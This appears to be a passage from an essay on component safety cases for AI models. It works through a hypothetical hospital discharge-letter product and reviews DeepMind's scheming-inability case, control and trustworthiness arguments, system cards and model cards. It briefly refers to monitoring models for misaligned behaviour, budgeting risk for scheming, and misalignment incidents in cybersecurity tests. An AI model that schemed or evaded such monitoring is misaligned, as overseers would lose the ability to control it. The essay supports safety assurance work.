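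Finally, the case had unresolved objections, some listed by DeepMind's researchers and others added by outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). For example, DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike update of 2024, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone although nobody was hiding anything. Their example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release, is weaker because the loss was less than half of their own threshold. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both the review and the trial, so this third obstacle partly reflects their own earlier judgment, but the first obstacle would have been enough on its own.

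The team then started a safety case of its own. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The team split that 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 20,000 for harm from human malice and 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and scheming. To guard against scheming, the team relied mainly on independent checks of the code and on physical limits that restrain the robots whatever their software does.

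The claim applies to one model version with its surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes during the three months, the company has to validate the agent again. Until it does, the agent can suggest code but cannot add it to the product. Engineers can therefore use the new version in a limited way while they test it, which makes it practical to follow prediction 5, that evidence about software applies only to the version it came from.

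The team did not finish the case, and had neither gathered evidence for the new checks nor derived the 1 in 10,000 target. It also assigned the whole risk allowance for scheming to the robots' code, which left nothing for harm the agent might do directly to the company's own systems. By the end, the imaginary managers were deciding only whether to spend more on preparation. The project did not cover mistakes, which matter most for discharge letters, because the team left them to a separate safety case. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that a safety case for a developer's internal use won't transfer to a customer, but weak evidence about what would work instead.

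### Which arguments could travel with a model?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe into several types, three of which matter here.

With an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Testers work out how somebody might cause the harm, design tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and show that the model fails them even after being fine-tuned to pass. Such an argument would suit a buyer well because it doesn't depend on the buyer's controls, and it should mostly still hold after the buyer's own fine-tuning, since the testers have already tried fine-tuning the model.

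A control argument is that the measures around a model would prevent the harm even if the model were able to cause it. It is useful to a buyer only if the buyer has the same measures. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind's inability case was arguably a control case, because it depended on Google's oversight. A hosted service can include some controls. For example, OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools in customers' products. If the discharge-letter firm gave its model no tools, which is the safer design, this monitoring would not cover it. The monitoring is also meant to catch misbehaviour rather than errors such as leaving a blood thinner out of a letter.

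An alignment argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, is that the model could cause harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends. This argument could also apply in a customer's product, since the good behaviour is supposed to be a property of the model. But the supplier would have to show that the behaviour continues in settings the supplier never tested, and a customer's fine-tuning could change that behaviour. Barrett and colleagues know of no component safety case of this kind.

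Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control and later on trustworthiness, as models become more capable. Barrett and colleagues think inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. Buyers would then lose the argument that transfers most easily, and would have to design controls and prove that they work.

The firm cannot make an inability argument for discharge letters, because any model that can write a letter can leave something out of it. It has to make a control argument instead, with ordinary software and doctors as the controls. To design those controls properly, the firm mainly needs the supplier to explain how the model fails.

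### What the supplier would hand over

Barrett and colleagues want suppliers to provide three kinds of information with a model, as makers of railway equipment list the conditions for using it safely. The examples below are invented and use the discharge-letter firm.

- Assumptions of use might be that the supplier's results apply only to English records of up to 50 pages, and that software must check every dose.
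- Characterised failure modes describe how the model goes wrong, and how often. The supplier might report that when a record contains two drug lists, the model merges them without comment in 3% of summaries.
- Evaluation data for an identified configuration are test results with the exact version, settings and instructions that produced them. The customer can see how capable a model its controls have to cope with, and which results no longer apply after a change.

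An engineer can act on details like these. If the firm knew about the two drug lists, its software could detect such records and leave those letters to a doctor. A warning that the model sometimes makes mistakes wouldn't be enough to build that check.

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case say developers should tell reviewers, among other things, how long the case is valid, what changes would invalidate it, and which parts the developers consider weakest. This information would help customers too. Suppliers don't usually point out their weakest evidence, but a customer who knew where it was could test there first.

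### What current documents provide

For the leading commercial models, the closest thing to a component safety case is a system card, in which the supplier reports its tests before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, in over 200 pages. It documents configuration well, identifying which of the two Anthropic used in each test. Unless it states otherwise, the results come from the final version. The card also reports that the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where it receives extra safety instructions. A firm that called the model directly with its own instructions could not count on the better result.

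The card discloses some failures. When the model answers factual questions from memory, it declines less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. This might worry a firm that wants its model to leave a gap when a blood result is missing, although a model that summarises a record doesn't have to rely on memory. The card spends at most two pages on the results of two healthcare benchmarks and has no section on omissions from summaries.

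For assumptions of use, Anthropic refers customers to a separate usage policy, which lists prohibited uses and the requirements for high-risk ones. The card adds that quality varies by language and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026, so the firm should test how the model handles drugs released later. Much of the card concerns dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a hospital supplier still has a lot to find out.

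Models with public weights come with model cards, which are usually much shorter. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Nearly all had a card and 75.2% had some specific safety information, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. The safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests, the failures observed, or the conditions that made them worse. More popular models were no better documented.

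The cards also rarely disclose in any standard way whether a model was trained on another model's output. The discharge-letter firm would need to know this before using one model to check another.

*Learning From the Best* (2026), a smaller study, found that 17 of 18 popular cards contained example code, while 12 had anything explicit on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. This suggests that the writers of these cards consider example code more important. Documentation also gets shorter as developers adapt models. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. Length is a crude measure, since a short card can refer readers to the original, but somebody who fine-tunes a model has more to explain.

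*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) also found gaps among developers who build on these models. Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, surveyed 86 and compared their concerns with 874 reported incidents. The developers generally knew what could go wrong, but often did too little about it when preparing a project and choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of concrete guidelines, made worse by poor documentation. The study excluded strictly safety-critical fields, where formal safety engineering is already compulsory. The discharge-letter firm may still resemble these developers, because British regulators would not treat its product as a medical device.

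Developers don't necessarily ask for safety evidence, though. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) counts 115 reported problems with information and documentation among people reusing models. More than half were questions about how to use something, and another 18 were requests for further resources and technical details, such as the original training settings. Perhaps developers have to get a model working before they can consider how it fails. But suppliers who mostly get requests for instructions have little reason to write a component safety case.

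### The discharge-letter system, claim by claim

Suppose the firm fine-tunes a hosted model. Ordinary software copies the drugs, doses and appointments into each letter, and the model writes only the account of the hospital stay. The top claim is that the signed letters are acceptably safe for adult inpatients at one named hospital. The table shows how the work of supporting that claim is divided.

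| Claim | Who can supply the evidence | Assumptions | Work left for the firm | Work left for the hospital | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm gets the model version that the supplier tested | Supplier | The firm uses the pinned version and documented settings | Check the version label and monitor for unannounced changes | None | A new version, different serving software or an alarm |
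| The supplier has found the original model's typical errors in summaries | Supplier | The hospital's records resemble those in the supplier's tests | Look for the same errors in draft letters | Explain local abbreviations and unusual records | A new version or a newly reported fault |
| Ordinary fine-tuning does not badly damage the model | Supplier | The firm's method and data resemble the supplier's trials | Compare the model before and after fine-tuning | None | A new version or fine-tuning method |
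| The fine-tuned model seldom omits or invents important facts | Firm | The test records resemble this hospital's patients | Have doctors compare drafts with records | Provide recent records, including rare cases | A change to the model, training letters, instructions or patients |
| Drugs, doses and appointments match the hospital's records | Firm | The records are right | Test the copying software | Keep the records up to date | A new records system |
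| The product cannot change a patient's record | Firm and hospital | Nobody gives it extra permissions | Build it without that access | Restrict its account | A new feature or permission |
| Signing doctors catch most of the remaining errors | Firm and hospital | Doctors have enough time and know the patient | Run a trial with errors the model has really made | Protect doctors' time and record their corrections | A new model, busier wards or different staff |
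| Somebody notices the errors that get through | Hospital | Family doctors report them | Investigate, and report model faults to the supplier | Collect reports and audit some signed letters | A serious incident or a rising error rate |

None of the supplier's claims is about discharge letters, so the supplier could write them once for each version and give the same document to a company that summarises legal files. This is consistent with prediction 2, that a mass-market supplier owes no safety case for any particular use. The firm has work in every row, even where the supplier provides the evidence, because it has to check that the supplier's assumptions hold in this product.

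The last column includes events as well as software changes because new information can make it necessary to review a claim even when the model hasn't changed. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

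The claims also need numbers, and the firm can divide up an allowance as RobotCorp's team did. Suppose the firm and the hospital decide that at most 1 signed letter in 1,000 may contain a serious error. They allow 1 in 5,000 for the copied facts, which leaves 4 in 5,000 for the model's account of the stay. How often the model may go wrong then depends on the doctors:

error rate allowed in drafts = error rate allowed in signed letters ÷ share of errors that doctors miss

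If doctors miss 20% of the errors, the model can make a serious error in at most 1 draft in 250. If they miss 40%, the limit is 1 in 500. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, the firm would need about 750 drafts without a serious error in the first case and about 1,500 in the second. At 15 minutes a draft, that is roughly 190 or 375 hours of doctors' time. So if the hospital cut staff on its wards and doctors started to miss more errors, the firm's evidence could become inadequate without any change to the product, and the firm would know only if the hospital told it.

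The 1 in 1,000 figure is made up, and a real firm would have to justify its own. Lee and colleagues observe that people often argue that an AI system is no worse than an existing process that nobody ever formally certified. The hospital could make this comparison by counting the serious errors in letters its doctors write without help. If doctors make many such errors, "no worse" is a poor standard, and the hospital should ask for an improvement.

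### Would it be worth the trouble?

A component safety case would take a lot of work. The outside review of DeepMind's case took six people about four person-months in total, for one round of comments on one kind of risk. The reviewers don't know whether they could have done it faster, and suppliers release new versions every few months. But if 500 medical customers each spent four person-months investigating the same model, they would use about 167 person-years. It would take much less work for the supplier to do it once, especially since it already runs many tests for its system card. However, the supplier would do the work while its customers got most of the benefit. It could charge for the document, as LynuxWorks expected to recover the cost of its evidence from many aircraft makers.

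Suppliers will also want to keep some of the evidence secret. The reviewers accept that developers may have to withhold some details, such as how sensitive monitoring works. They want developers to state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders. The discharge-letter firm, however, needs very little secret evidence. The rate at which a model leaves drugs out of summaries reveals almost nothing about how the supplier trained it. Customers have reason to want that figure because it might show that the supplier's model is worse than a competitor's.

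A more worrying objection is that an impressive document from a famous company could stop people asking questions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of "paper safety", an empty bureaucratic exercise, as the Nimrod review also did. They criticise much recent work on advanced AI for justifying a system only after development, on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They also object to dividing a safety case by stage of development, since engineers can then lose sight of the whole.

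This is a good argument against accepting a component safety case in place of one for the finished product. It is a weaker argument against using the component safety case as evidence, as long as the firm remains responsible for the whole product and keeps its own safety case up to date until it retires the product. Feakins and colleagues themselves want a safety case to run from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

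Barrett and colleagues suggest three tests of whether the person who approves a product understands its safety case. The approver explains the argument without help, predicts what would follow if some of the evidence proved unreliable, and looks for an error that an expert has planted in the case. The team did not run these tests, but preparing them led members to admit gaps in their own understanding of the case, even though they had worked on it. A hospital's clinical safety officer could take the planted-error test in an afternoon. If the officer missed a claim that doctors catch 99% of errors when the trial had found 80%, the hospital would know that the officer had not read the safety case properly.

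The remaining objection is that a general-purpose model has endless uses, so nobody could finish a safety case for it. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour varies with its instructions, and that its risks change with fine-tuning and the software around it. A supplier's figure for omissions could therefore be wrong for a firm that words its instructions differently.

This would prevent a supplier from showing that a model is safe for everything, but the supplier doesn't have to show that. It can make a few claims that matter to every customer, such as those in the first and third rows of the table, and add measurements for common tasks such as summarising long documents. For each task, it should try several sets of instructions and publish the range of results. If omissions varied from 1% to 6% across ten sensible sets of instructions, the discharge-letter firm would know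 that its wording mattered and that it had to measure the result itself. The supplier should state that it makes no claim about tasks it hasn't tested, so that customers know they have to pay for all the testing.
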